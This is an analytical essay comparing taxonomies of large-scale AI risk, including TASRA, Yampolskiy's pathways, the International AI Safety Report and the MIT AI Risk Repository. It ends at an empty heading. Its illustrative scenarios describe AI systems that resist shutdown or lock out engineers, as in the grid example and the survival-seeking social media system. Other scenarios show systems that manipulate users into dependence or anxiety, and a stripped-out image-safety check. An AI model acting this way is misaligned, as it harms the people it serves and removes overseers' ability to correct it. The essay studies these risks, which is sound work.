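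In November 2016, the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that the charges included contributing to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that authorities said his bogus trades had helped to start it. Sarao meant to deceive other traders at their expense, so an analyst who focused on his software could classify the crash as "criminal weaponization".

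The same few minutes of trading therefore fit at least three leaves, depending on which algorithm counts as "the AI technology". This is the boundary problem from fault tree analysis, and a fault tree handles it better than a classification tree, where the analyst has to pick one leaf. A fault tree could include the selling program, the unsettled market, the high-frequency traders and the spoofing together, with gates showing which combinations were enough to cause a crash.

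Regulators didn't have to settle who was to blame before acting. Chilton wanted circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move too far, and Daly pointed to an existing trial of them and to plans for a single audit trail covering the whole market. A circuit breaker can interrupt a crash no matter who started it, which supports Critch and Russell's view that some harms need system-wide remedies. But the CFTC later sought more than $38 million in penalties from Sarao, whose plea came six years after the crash. His case suggests that it can be premature to conclude that "nobody in particular" is to blame.

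### Unintended harm from a single creator

The next three leaves are for technology from one accountable group that doesn't mean to hurt anyone.

In the first story under "bigger than expected", a social media company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters. Somebody accidentally leaks the collection, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse its lines as "scientifically proven insults". In the second, a chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in a six-month trial. Its makers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often tells them to get some distance from what is stressing them. One person might ignore this, but whole groups of friends hear it at once, and many leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed the effect because it hadn't recruited groups of friends.

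Critch and Russell recommend professional standards that encourage developers to anticipate such outcomes, as well as AI systems that can predict and limit their own impact. A system could do this with an internal model of the world or by responding to an impact score from a trusted outside source. It should also become more cautious as the number of copies grows. If a bot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, that person has a pleasant walk, but a million bots giving the same advice would produce a dangerous crowd. They acknowledge that these ideas were preliminary in 2023 and that nobody had yet applied them to language systems.

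One story illustrates the "worse than expected" category with a technology company that has a billion users and adds an email assistant that suggests replies and explains its reasons. People accept more suggestions when the explanation makes them nervous about offending somebody, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. After some years, much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. In a second story, governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties. The mediator learns to settle small disputes while making the agreements more and more complicated, which keeps the governments dependent on it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

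In both stories, the developers train the system to increase use, which they mistake for benefit. As a remedy, Critch and Russell propose research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to serve its users' interests. They warn about deception, systems that resist being switched off, and what they call racketeering, in which a system creates problems that make its user need it more. One partial solution is an assistance game, in which the system's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. The system then has less reason to deceive the person, because deception would corrupt the information it needs. The method can still fail if its designers specify the game badly, and in its simplest form it doesn't deal with a system that changes what people want. Protecting society is even harder, because the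 game then needs at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and everybody else.

In the story for "willful indifference," a company called X-corp uses software that automatically runs A/B tests, trying different versions of a product on users and keeping whichever performs better. The tests reveal that X-corp gains users when people create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't make sense of the software, no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and the audit finds no fault. Critch and Russell call for laws and industry norms that require companies to track their effects on users' well-being. They also want AI systems that people can interpret, so that indifferent companies find it harder to ignore the harm they cause.

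X-corp's software and the AI mediator learn much the same harmful strategy, but people at X-corp have warned the company. Separating the two cases is useful because they call for different action. The mediator's developers need better ways to measure whether their product is helping. X-corp already has reason to worry and needs somebody outside the company with the power to make it act.

### Intentional harm

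Critch and Russell include no stories about weapons because they think the dangers are easy to imagine. For example, criminals could use delivery drones to carry explosives, or alter a therapy program so that it traumatises its users.

Critch and Russell focus on stopping people from modifying software for such purposes. Suppose a developer wants to release a program that describes images, but doesn't want anyone to use it to study individuals. The developer can add a second program that checks each image first and rejects any that show a person. A hacker could remove the check, so the developer scrambles the combined program to make it very hard to take apart without changing its answers. Hackers eventually broke earlier methods of scrambling. Critch and Russell place more hope in a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, though they considered it too inefficient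 for practical use in 2023.

The same protection could keep AI weapons from states that have no strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, Critch and Russell suggest using AI to make war less attractive by helping governments negotiate or share control of powerful systems. They propose starting small, with a video game in which Alice can see the goal but only Bob has the controller. Alice loses points if she writes to Bob herself, but not if she sends a message suggested by an AI assistant. The assistant succeeds if its suggestions help them win while losing few points.

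A mediator of this kind might also close a deal by proposing terms that look good to Bob but will turn out badly for him. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet, which both sides accept because each expects to win. They acknowledge that AI peacemaking is unlikely to succeed. It is also the remedy least suited to the type of harm it addresses, since a government that intends to attack has little reason to accept a mediator.

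### Does every harm have a place?

Either the first "no" or five "yes" answers determine where a harm belongs, so each harm has exactly one place in the tree. This is unusual among taxonomies of AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reports that many are comprehensive but let a risk fall into several categories, while others are compact but leave risks out. When Critch announced TASRA in June 2023, he hoped it would persuade more people to use logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks.

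The guarantee still depends on every question having a definite answer. Asking first about a unified group avoids the problem Critch and Russell found in Yampolskiy's taxonomy, because it removes harms with no single creator before the questions about what the creators expected or wanted. Critch and Russell call the first leaf a "hedge" in case the other five don't cover everything.

The hedge doesn't help when people within one company disagree, a problem that Critch and Russell don't address. Suppose the triage company's statisticians warn that the model has seen too few elderly patients, the chief executive thinks they are exaggerating, and the board never hears about it. The company is clearly one accountable group, so the answer to the first question is "yes", but it is unclear whether "the creators" expected a substantial risk. The deaths are "worse than expected" if the chief executive's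 opinion counts, but they belong under "willful indifference" if the better-informed statisticians' opinion does. An analyst could keep the tree exhaustive by treating every divided company as a diffuse group, but most large companies would then end up in the first leaf.

The order of the questions also leads to odd classifications. If a fraudster writes an AI program to cheat a few dozen pensioners, it might spread and empty bank accounts across the country. Because he never expected a major impact on society, the questioning stops before anyone asks whether he meant harm, and his fraud falls into the same category as an accidental laboratory leak. If two countries' automated weapons react to each other and start a war that neither government wanted, the war could count as diffusion of responsibility because no single group created the combination, even though states built all the weapons.

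TASRA borrows the idea of exhaustive branching from fault tree analysis. It comes closer to being exhaustive than real fault trees do, because its branches are based on broad categories of people and intentions rather than particular failures.

As a result, it lacks most of what makes a fault tree useful to an engineer. Redrawn as a fault tree, it would contain only "exclusive OR" gates, which Vesely and colleagues define as having an output that occurs when exactly one of the inputs does. Each leaf would be a minimal cut set on its own, so an engineer couldn't use the cut sets to find out which failures have to coincide or which safeguard to strengthen. Critch and Russell also give no probabilities. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) still describes TASRA as based on a fault tree analysis and as a complex taxonomy with six levels, although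 it is a chain of five questions with six leaves.

The production web would suit a fault tree better. The top event could be "automated companies deprive people of what they need to live". An AND gate below it would combine the spread of the technology, the transfer of control, the failure to agree on a slowdown and the companies' lack of any reason to protect people. Competitive pressure contributes to at least two of these. It pushes companies to hand over control and, in one of Critch's versions, also pushes countries to loosen regulations to attract automated businesses. It is therefore a common cause, so treating the events as independent would probably understate the risk of catastrophe.

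### Beliefs and precautions

The same product can move between leaves as its creators learn more. The company behind the email assistant doesn't know at first that the assistant is making people anxious. If the company finds out and changes nothing, any further harm belongs under "willful indifference".

A developer can also change its own classification by disclosing risks. In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critch and Russell mention the statement as evidence of growing concern, but don't discuss what it implies for the signatories' place in their tree. Signing doesn't necessarily mean expecting danger from one's own product. But if a developer publishes that its own models pose a substantial risk to society, the answer to the third question becomes "yes", and any unintended societal-scale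 harm from those models falls under "willful indifference". A competitor that sells a similar model without ever investigating the danger gets the milder label "worse than expected". If courts or regulators relied on these labels, developers would have a reason to avoid looking for risks, or at least to avoid writing them down.

None of the five questions concerns precautions. Suppose two triage companies both expect their models to pose a substantial risk. One tests its model on every hospital's own records, pays for a national reporting system and promises to withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. The other does nothing. If thousands of patients die anyway, the taxonomy places both cases under "willful indifference". Critch and Russell describe this category as creators willfully allowing widespread harm while pursuing a goal such as profit or influence. Neither the label nor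 the description fits the careful company. A further question about whether the creators took reasonable precautions would separate the two companies without leaving any case out, though somebody would have to decide what counts as reasonable.

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which deals with crimes involving many interacting AI agents, uses a simpler division that doesn't depend on what developers expected. It separates harms that people design into the agents from harms that emerge unpredictably despite a benign design. Responsibility is easier to trace for designed harms, while emergent harms are hard to fit into the usual legal categories. But this division is too coarse to distinguish X-corp from a company that had no warning, or a careful developer from a reckless one.

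Critch and Russell chose accountability because they think it helps people see where new risks may appear and which policies might work, so they can reply that they aren't trying to judge past cases. Before releasing a product, a developer could go through the leaves and ask how the product might end up in each. Disputes about which leaf is correct would matter much less, since a product that could end up in three leaves would need three sets of safeguards.

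This is a good reply, but by Critch and Russell's own test a taxonomy has to reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions. The evidence that theirs reveals new risks is weak. Critch had described the production web two years before TASRA, and he credits the blogger Scott Alexander with describing a similar "ascended economy" in 2016. Critch also expected many of the paper's ideas to be familiar to readers of the Alignment Forum, where he announced it.

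The case is stronger for interventions, because the types call for different policies, as the contrast between X-corp and the AI mediator illustrates. But TASRA doesn't separate developers by the precautions they take, so a careful developer and a reckless one can fall in the same leaf, with the same recommended remedies. A regulator might want to help the careful one share its safety findings and stop the reckless one from releasing its model.

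## What changes when the tree starts with a different question?

Critch and Russell first ask whether one group is accountable for an AI technology. All five of their questions concern the people who created it, so nothing in their tree depends on what happened inside the AI system. Other taxonomists first ask when a system became dangerous, whether anyone misused it, or whether anyone meant to kill. The choice of first question matters because an early answer can end the questioning before the analyst reaches an equally important cause.

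### Where the danger came from

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts AI systems by when and how they became dangerous. The danger can arise before or after deployment and from any of four causes, which makes eight categories.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds an autonomous weapon | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible |
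| By mistake | Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | A system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Somebody runs an AI program found in a signal from aliens | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A self-improving system behaves well for years, then takes over |

"Independently" covers changes that a system makes to itself, so the AI itself can be a source of danger, which it can't be in TASRA. Timing is also useful, because tests before release might reveal an existing flaw but not what a hacker will do a year later.

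Yampolskiy concedes that most problems could fit several categories, and he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. The distinction between before and after deployment is also less clear when a system keeps rewriting itself. Whether a system belongs under "by mistake" depends on who is judging. For example, Islamic State might correctly design an AI system to enforce its version of religious law. Yampolskiy lists this system under mistakes because people in the West would consider it malevolent.

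Critch and Russell's objection concerns interacting systems with no single intention behind them. Yampolskiy writes that a group of AI systems may be dangerous even if each one is safe, but he puts such groups under "independently", his category for systems that modify themselves. The objection is fair because he has no suitable category for this danger. Trading algorithms, for example, can set off a market crash without modifying themselves. *The AI risk repository* still uses his taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes, partly because it was simple and widely cited.

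Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, drop the timing and keep four kinds of cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race ("environmental/structural"), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They cite Yampolskiy for the division, but their categories match his only loosely. His "environment" includes alien signals and cosmic rays, while theirs includes rival companies and armies that push one another to release unsafe systems. Their version of this category is a considerable improvement, because governments can regulate competition.

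The accidental category also changes. Yampolskiy looks for mistakes in the system's design or in the commands people give it. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger disasters and look at the organisation behind the system. They ask whether it invests in safety research, protects its models from theft and listens to employees who raise concerns. TASRA leaves out these precautions, so an analyst who starts with Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy has a much better chance of telling a careful developer from a reckless one.

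### The last cause and the causes behind it

People often divide AI risk into misuse, where people use AI for harmful ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Policymakers then try to stop the malicious user or make the engineer more careful. But sometimes changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce the risk. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

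Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective. It covers both how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape AI. Their example of incentives shaping AI is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

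Structural harm can occur even when a technology works as intended and nobody misuses it. Some historians believe that the interlocking timetables of European railways contributed to the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country to track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. An analyst who asked only about misuse and accidents would probably miss this risk.

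"Structural" works less well as a third category alongside misuse and accidents because it overlaps with both. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present their structural perspective as a complement to the other two, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also describes the overlap. It adds that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Nearly every company has competitors, so an analyst can find a structural cause behind almost any commercial failure.

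Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wants people to stop using this dichotomy without caveats. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, while "misuse" suggests a villain. In his view, catastrophe is more likely to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk of it for a large personal benefit.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that implies nobody did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers makes the solution sound like taking more care, when their incentives push them to take less. Steven Byrnes defended the division for a different reason. Newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe would need somebody who wanted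 it, and he finds it hard to persuade them otherwise without a word for catastrophes nobody wanted.

Much of this argument is about the connotations of one word. Shah and Krueger can also both be right, because who is to blame and how to prevent a repeat are separate questions. Uber's engineers chose to turn off the brake, but other engineers under the same pressure might have done the same.

Competitive pressure is harder to find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are those that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Neither meaning is quite what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by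 "structural". The report does discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety, but as an obstacle to managing risk rather than as a risk. That is reasonable, since a race harms nobody until somebody releases something dangerous, but a policymaker who reads only the list of risks won't see competition on it.

Bengio and colleagues also split the loss of human control between headings. They put it under malfunctions, although they note that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to escape control. The gradual loss of control that comes from people relying on AI for too many decisions falls partly under systemic risks.

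### Did anybody intend to kill?

Two years after TASRA, Critch published another taxonomy with a narrower top event. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They wrote it to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask, "But how?"

In this taxonomy, the first question is whether the killing was intentional. If not, the omnicide is classed as unintentional. If so, the next question is who intended it: a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. Each of the five resulting categories comes with a story.

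| Category | Story |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| Intentional, by states | Automated armies answer each border violation with a larger attack, until a world war kills almost everyone. |
| Intentional, by institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. |
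| Intentional, by individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack on all of humanity in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw in the plan. |
| Intentional, by AI | A social media system tries to secure its own survival and helps to set up a government of AI systems, which later uses people as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman state that every omnicide falls into at least one category. Some could fall into several, for example if a government and a terrorist group both meant to kill. To make the categories mutually exclusive, they add a rule that each event goes into the first category that fits. The order is states, institutions, individuals, and then AI. An AI system's intent therefore determines the label only if the event doesn't fit an earlier category based on human intent to kill.

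They also count an omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill only some of the victims. They compare this to transferred intent in homicide law, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another can still be guilty of murder. In the story about states, the governments intend their weapons to kill, so the result is intentional omnicide even though no government wants to end humanity. In TASRA, a war that automated weapons start without either government wanting it could count as diffusion of responsibility. The weapons and the deaths could be the same in both cases.

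Rob Bensinger, a reader of Krueger's post, proposed nearly the opposite rule. He imagined somebody who uses AI to try to become a dictator but fails to control it. Bensinger would group the resulting disaster with accidents, because the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference if the AI doesn't carry them out. Critch and Tsimerman would call it intentional if the plan included killing opponents and almost everyone died as a result. Their rule suits somebody who wants to deter would-be killers, while Bensinger's suits an engineer who wants to know why the system didn't obey.

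Transferred intent and the first-match rule leave few stories in the AI category. In Critch and Tsimerman's own story about AI, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the machines' rule and people who reject it. Many of the fighters surely meant to kill. If the later extermination counts as a result of that war, the story belongs in one of the human categories. The story about unintentional omnicide has a similar problem, because the machines kill human protesters "as pests" before most of the others starve. Critch and Tsimerman presumably think these killings are too loosely connected to the final outcome to change the label, but they don't explain how close the connection has to be.

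It is also unclear what it means for an AI system to intend something. Critch and Tsimerman write that their social media system "realizes" that humans might shut it off and "decides" to acquire more skills, but they don't define intent. It could be defined by behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues do for deception, which they define by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious. By analogy, a system might intend deaths if it selects actions because they kill people, and changes its actions when they no longer kill people. Investigators would then have to distinguish it from a system that gives human deaths no weight. That could be very difficult after a catastrophe, particularly one with almost no survivors.

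Critch and Tsimerman criticise TASRA for having no variable for whether humans are involved in causing a catastrophe, or how many. They are right, since TASRA separates states from criminals but not a lone terrorist from a large criminal organisation. They also say it doesn't explicitly consider omnicide, which is true of its categories, although humanity dies out in one ending of its production web story.

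Their own taxonomy deliberately excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. Its five categories therefore cover ways humanity could be killed, but not every way it could disappear. Their taxonomy also mostly leaves out AI's other ethical problems and its benefits, which they expect companies to advertise thoroughly.

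They also propose no solutions, because any means of preventing omnicide gives somebody the power to prevent it, and they consider who should hold that power too political a question for their paper. This makes the taxonomy harder to defend by TASRA's test of usefulness. Without interventions, its value depends on whether the stories show readers dangers they hadn't considered.

### One disaster, several labels

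Suppose a company builds an AI system to run electricity grids. Competitors are about to launch similar products, so the company cuts its testing from six months to six weeks. During training, the grid never had a blackout while its reserves were full, and the system learned to protect the reserves instead of the power supply, a goal nobody gave it. In a heatwave, it cuts off whole cities to save power and locks out the engineers who try to overrule it. Thousands of people die before the engineers regain control.

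Researchers have seen a harmless version of this error. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

The taxonomies classify the grid disaster as follows:

| Taxonomy | Label | Role of competition in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Worse than expected | None |
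| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | None |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with a structural cause | The structural cause |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race, organisational risk and rogue AI | A source of risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | An obstacle to managing risk |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Unintentional, if almost everyone died | None |

A small change in the facts can alter one label and leave the others unchanged. If the company's managers had expected a substantial risk, Critch and Russell's label would become "willful indifference", but Bengio and colleagues would still classify the disaster as a malfunction. If the system had learned its goal from live data after its release, only Yampolskiy's label would change. If it had cut the power in order to kill people who might switch it off, any resulting omnicide would be "intentional, by AI". TASRA's label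 would stay the same, because its question about intent concerns only the creators.

Hendrycks and colleagues can give three labels because they don't require their categories to be mutually exclusive. They describe a similar sequence, in which a race and weak organisational safety lead to the release of a powerful system that people can't control.

But suppose a regulator needs one label per disaster and uses the first-match rule. Competition shortened the testing, the company took too few precautions, and the system pursued a goal of its own, so three of the four categories fit the disaster. If the regulator asks about competition first, the disaster is an AI race, and the obvious response is a safety rule that binds every competitor. If it asks about precautions first, the disaster is an organisational failure, which suggests outside audits. If it asks about the system's goals first, the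 disaster is a rogue AI, and the regulator may fund technical research or keep AI out of infrastructure that is too costly to shut down. After a hundred such disasters, the official statistics would show a hundred races and no rogue AIs, or the reverse, depending only on the order of the questions.

The order of the questions also affects classification within TASRA. If its question about intent came before its question about impact, the case of the fraudster whose program spreads further than he expected would move from "bigger than expected" to criminal weaponization.

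A fault tree avoids this problem because the order of the causes under an AND gate makes no difference. In the grid disaster, one branch would be the system's mistaken goal and another would be the failure to catch it in testing. Competition would appear below that second branch, as a reason the tests were short. Bengio and colleagues reason similarly under their "malfunctions" heading, where they write that a loss of control would need an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. An engineer could draw these as three branches under an AND gate and look for the easiest one to block.

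Another option is to record several answers for each risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the choice of categories in this literature "fairly subjective" and describes risks on seven dimensions instead:

- whether the harm is intentional
- whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted
- whether humans, AI or both are the source
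- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact, for example through feedback
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one

None of Chin's dimensions comes first, so the answer on one can't hide the answer on another. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, but a regulator wouldn't need a separate plan for each, because Chin attaches precautions to individual answers. For example, he recommends customer checks for intentional harms and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for harms whose causes interact.

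Competition still has no dimension of its own, and the answers still require judgement. Chin classifies the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning it mostly affects people directly involved in the activity. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with the attack.

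## Do top-down trees cover the risks that have been catalogued?

One way to check a top-down tree is to compare it with a list of risks compiled without it. The MIT AI Risk Repository is suitable because it draws on 74 earlier frameworks, including TASRA. A tree can fail the comparison by having no leaf for a listed risk. A failure that is harder to detect is when the risk does fit under a leaf, but the leaf is so broad that nobody working from the tree would have thought of the risk.

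### How the compilers built the catalogue

The compilers searched research databases in April 2024 for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. With citations and experts' suggestions, they had 17,288 documents to consider. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions and puts the documents most likely to be relevant at the front of the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, provided that four key papers they already knew about, including TASRA, had appeared. Three did, but a bug had moved the fourth several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers switched to a different model, and the paper appeared within two suggestions. They screened 7,945 documents in total, and the whole search yielded 43 that met their criteria.

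Five people then copied the categories and subcategories from these documents into a database, keeping the original wording. The first version held 777 risks. The compilers later added 31 documents that experts and users had recommended. The last nine came in Version 4, which added about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The version that the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026 has 1,725.

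That total counts entries, and several entries can describe the same risk. More than half of the frameworks mention leaks of private information, for example, and each mention is a separate entry. Some entries aren't risks at all, such as a heading that reads "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation could do harm. *The AI risk repository* reports that its compilers could classify 1,480 entries by cause and 1,506 by kind of harm.

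The catalogue also has gaps because its selection rules excluded taxonomies limited to one industry, place or kind of risk. A danger that only specialists in medical diagnosis have written about could be missing, for example, and a tree that matches the catalogue perfectly might still omit it.

### A grid instead of a tree

The compilers classify each entry by cause using three questions, which they developed from Yampolskiy's taxonomy. They ask whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They can also answer "other" to any of the questions.

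| Question | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

This arrangement is a grid, like Chin's seven dimensions. The analyst asks every question about every case, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, whereas in TASRA the analyst stops at the first "no". Asking all five of TASRA's yes-or-no questions every time would give 2⁵ = 32 combinations instead of six leaves, although some would make little sense. The fraudster whose program spreads further than he expected would then be recorded as having meant harm.

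The dimensions of a grid are independent in that an answer to one question doesn't rule out any answer to another, but the answers can still be correlated. If they weren't, entries about humans intentionally causing harm after deployment would make up about 8% of the total (0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62). They make up 18%, the largest share of any combination. Entries about AI systems unintentionally causing harm after deployment have the second-largest share, at 14%.

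These figures show which risks people have written about, which may differ from the risks that are likely to occur. The compilers say the right balance between risks before and after deployment would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which they didn't collect. But they worry that so much attention to deployed systems could lead people to overlook dangers that arise during development.

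The answer "other" makes the grid exhaustive, but adding up the combinations shows that only about half of the classified entries have a definite answer to all three questions. For entity, "other" includes both harms that arise from people and AI interacting and descriptions too vague to classify, so the 20% of entries in that category doesn't measure how common interaction is. The triage disaster would probably be classified as "other", because the model gave bad scores and the staff followed them.

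The grid and TASRA also use "intentional" differently. X-corp, the company whose tests showed that it gained users by creating problems for them, didn't set out to hurt anyone, so Critch and Russell answer "no" to their question about intent. But the harm was an expected result of pursuing profit, so it is intentional by the grid's definition. The numbers of intentional harms in the two taxonomies therefore can't be compared directly.

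### Where the categories overlap

To classify risks by kind of harm, the compilers started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. They used it to classify 100 entries, noted which ones didn't fit, revised the categories and repeated the process. The main additions were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers, and failures of governance. The resulting domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as "privacy & security", divided into 24 subdomains.

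The weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap because of how the compilers define them. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers people using AI to build or use weapons. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping to develop weapons, and its definition mentions harm by malicious people.

The compilers moved this boundary more than once. An early draft listed lethal autonomous weapons among the failures of AI systems, but the final version groups them with cyberattacks and other weapons, on the grounds that people usually decide to use them. Until the last round of revisions, dangerous capabilities were part of the subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals. The compilers then separated what a system can do from what it tends to do.

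The recorded cause tends to differ between subdomains. The catalogue lists humans as the cause in 76% of the entries under weapons and cyberattacks, and AI as the cause in 90% of those under dangerous capabilities. "Terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen" and "AI could acquire the ability to design pathogens" may describe the same disaster, but the catalogue would probably list a human cause for the first and an AI cause for the second.

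Filing each entry once keeps the compilers from counting it twice, but separate risk estimates for each subdomain can still overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, lists dangerous capabilities as one of the five most severe risks and weapons and cyberattacks as another. The experts may have had some of the same attacks in mind for both, in which case adding the two estimates would overstate the danger.

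### Would two people choose the same category?

Percentages like these are meaningful only if different people would classify the same entry in the same way. There is little evidence on this for the Repository. A single reviewer classified each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. The compilers acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether other people can use the categories reliably, and recommend a study with outside coders.

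They do report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 documents (91%) in a trial before the main screening. But the reviewers were deciding whether a document was relevant, not which category a risk belonged in. Relevant documents were also very rare, so two reviewers could have agreed on most documents by rejecting nearly all of them.

Researchers often correct for this problem with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

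κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two coders who assigned the timing of each risk at random, but in the proportions that the Repository reports, would agree about 46% of the time (0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25²). If two real coders agreed on 80% of the entries, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63. With the 24 subdomains, chance agreement is about 5%, so the same 80% would give a kappa of about 0.79. A study of the Repository would therefore need to report a separate result for each question.

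Some of the existing classifications look disputable. Yampolskiy's taxonomy includes a military that builds an autonomous weapon, but the compilers list nothing from it under weapons and cyberattacks. The taxonomy's only entry in the malicious use domain is under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The compilers may have had a good reason, since they worked from an author's categories and descriptions and not necessarily from every example, but a second coder might have chosen differently.

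Real incidents are probably harder to classify than published descriptions of risk. The Repository's coders record the cause an author gives, but someone classifying an incident has to work out the cause, often from a few news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes both of the Repository's taxonomies, but its description of the domain taxonomy lists 23 categories instead of 24. An analyst would have to reconcile the two versions before comparing the incidents with the latest catalogue.

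The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, which makes it practical to process many of them. A model can be consistent more easily than a group of people can, but it can also make the same mistake every time. Its labels need to be checked against those of several people who classified the same incidents independently. If those people disagree with each other, the model's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence that its labels are correct.

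TASRA would be especially hard to apply to real incidents. Three of its five questions concern what the creators expected or intended, which news reports seldom establish. The 2010 flash crash fits at least three leaves even after years of investigation. People would probably agree much more on how to classify Critch and Russell's own stories, because a story can state what its characters believed. A test using only those stories would therefore be too easy.

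### A hierarchy without a top event

A taxonomy can look like a top-down tree without starting from a top event. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) identified 314 kinds of risk in 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They arranged these risks in four levels, with four categories at the top: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

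Like TASRA, this hierarchy has a few broad categories above many narrow ones, but its narrow categories come from rules that governments and companies had already written, and the broad ones organise them. The method doesn't guarantee that the 314 categories are exhaustive, and a government ban on something new would require another.

The advantage is detail, because a tester can turn a specific prohibition into a set of requests and see whether a model refuses them. "Worse than expected" is too vague to test this way.

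The disadvantage is that policies mostly cover what their authors thought to prohibit. The Repository includes a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng, apparently this one, and the Repository's compilers found that it covers 11 of their 24 subdomains. None of the 11 is in the domain for AI safety failures, which includes systems that pursue their own goals. This may be because a company's usage policy tells customers what they may not do, and customers can't guarantee how the model will behave. The hierarchy has 314 categories and is much more detailed than TASRA, but it still seems to have gaps.

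### What the trees reach

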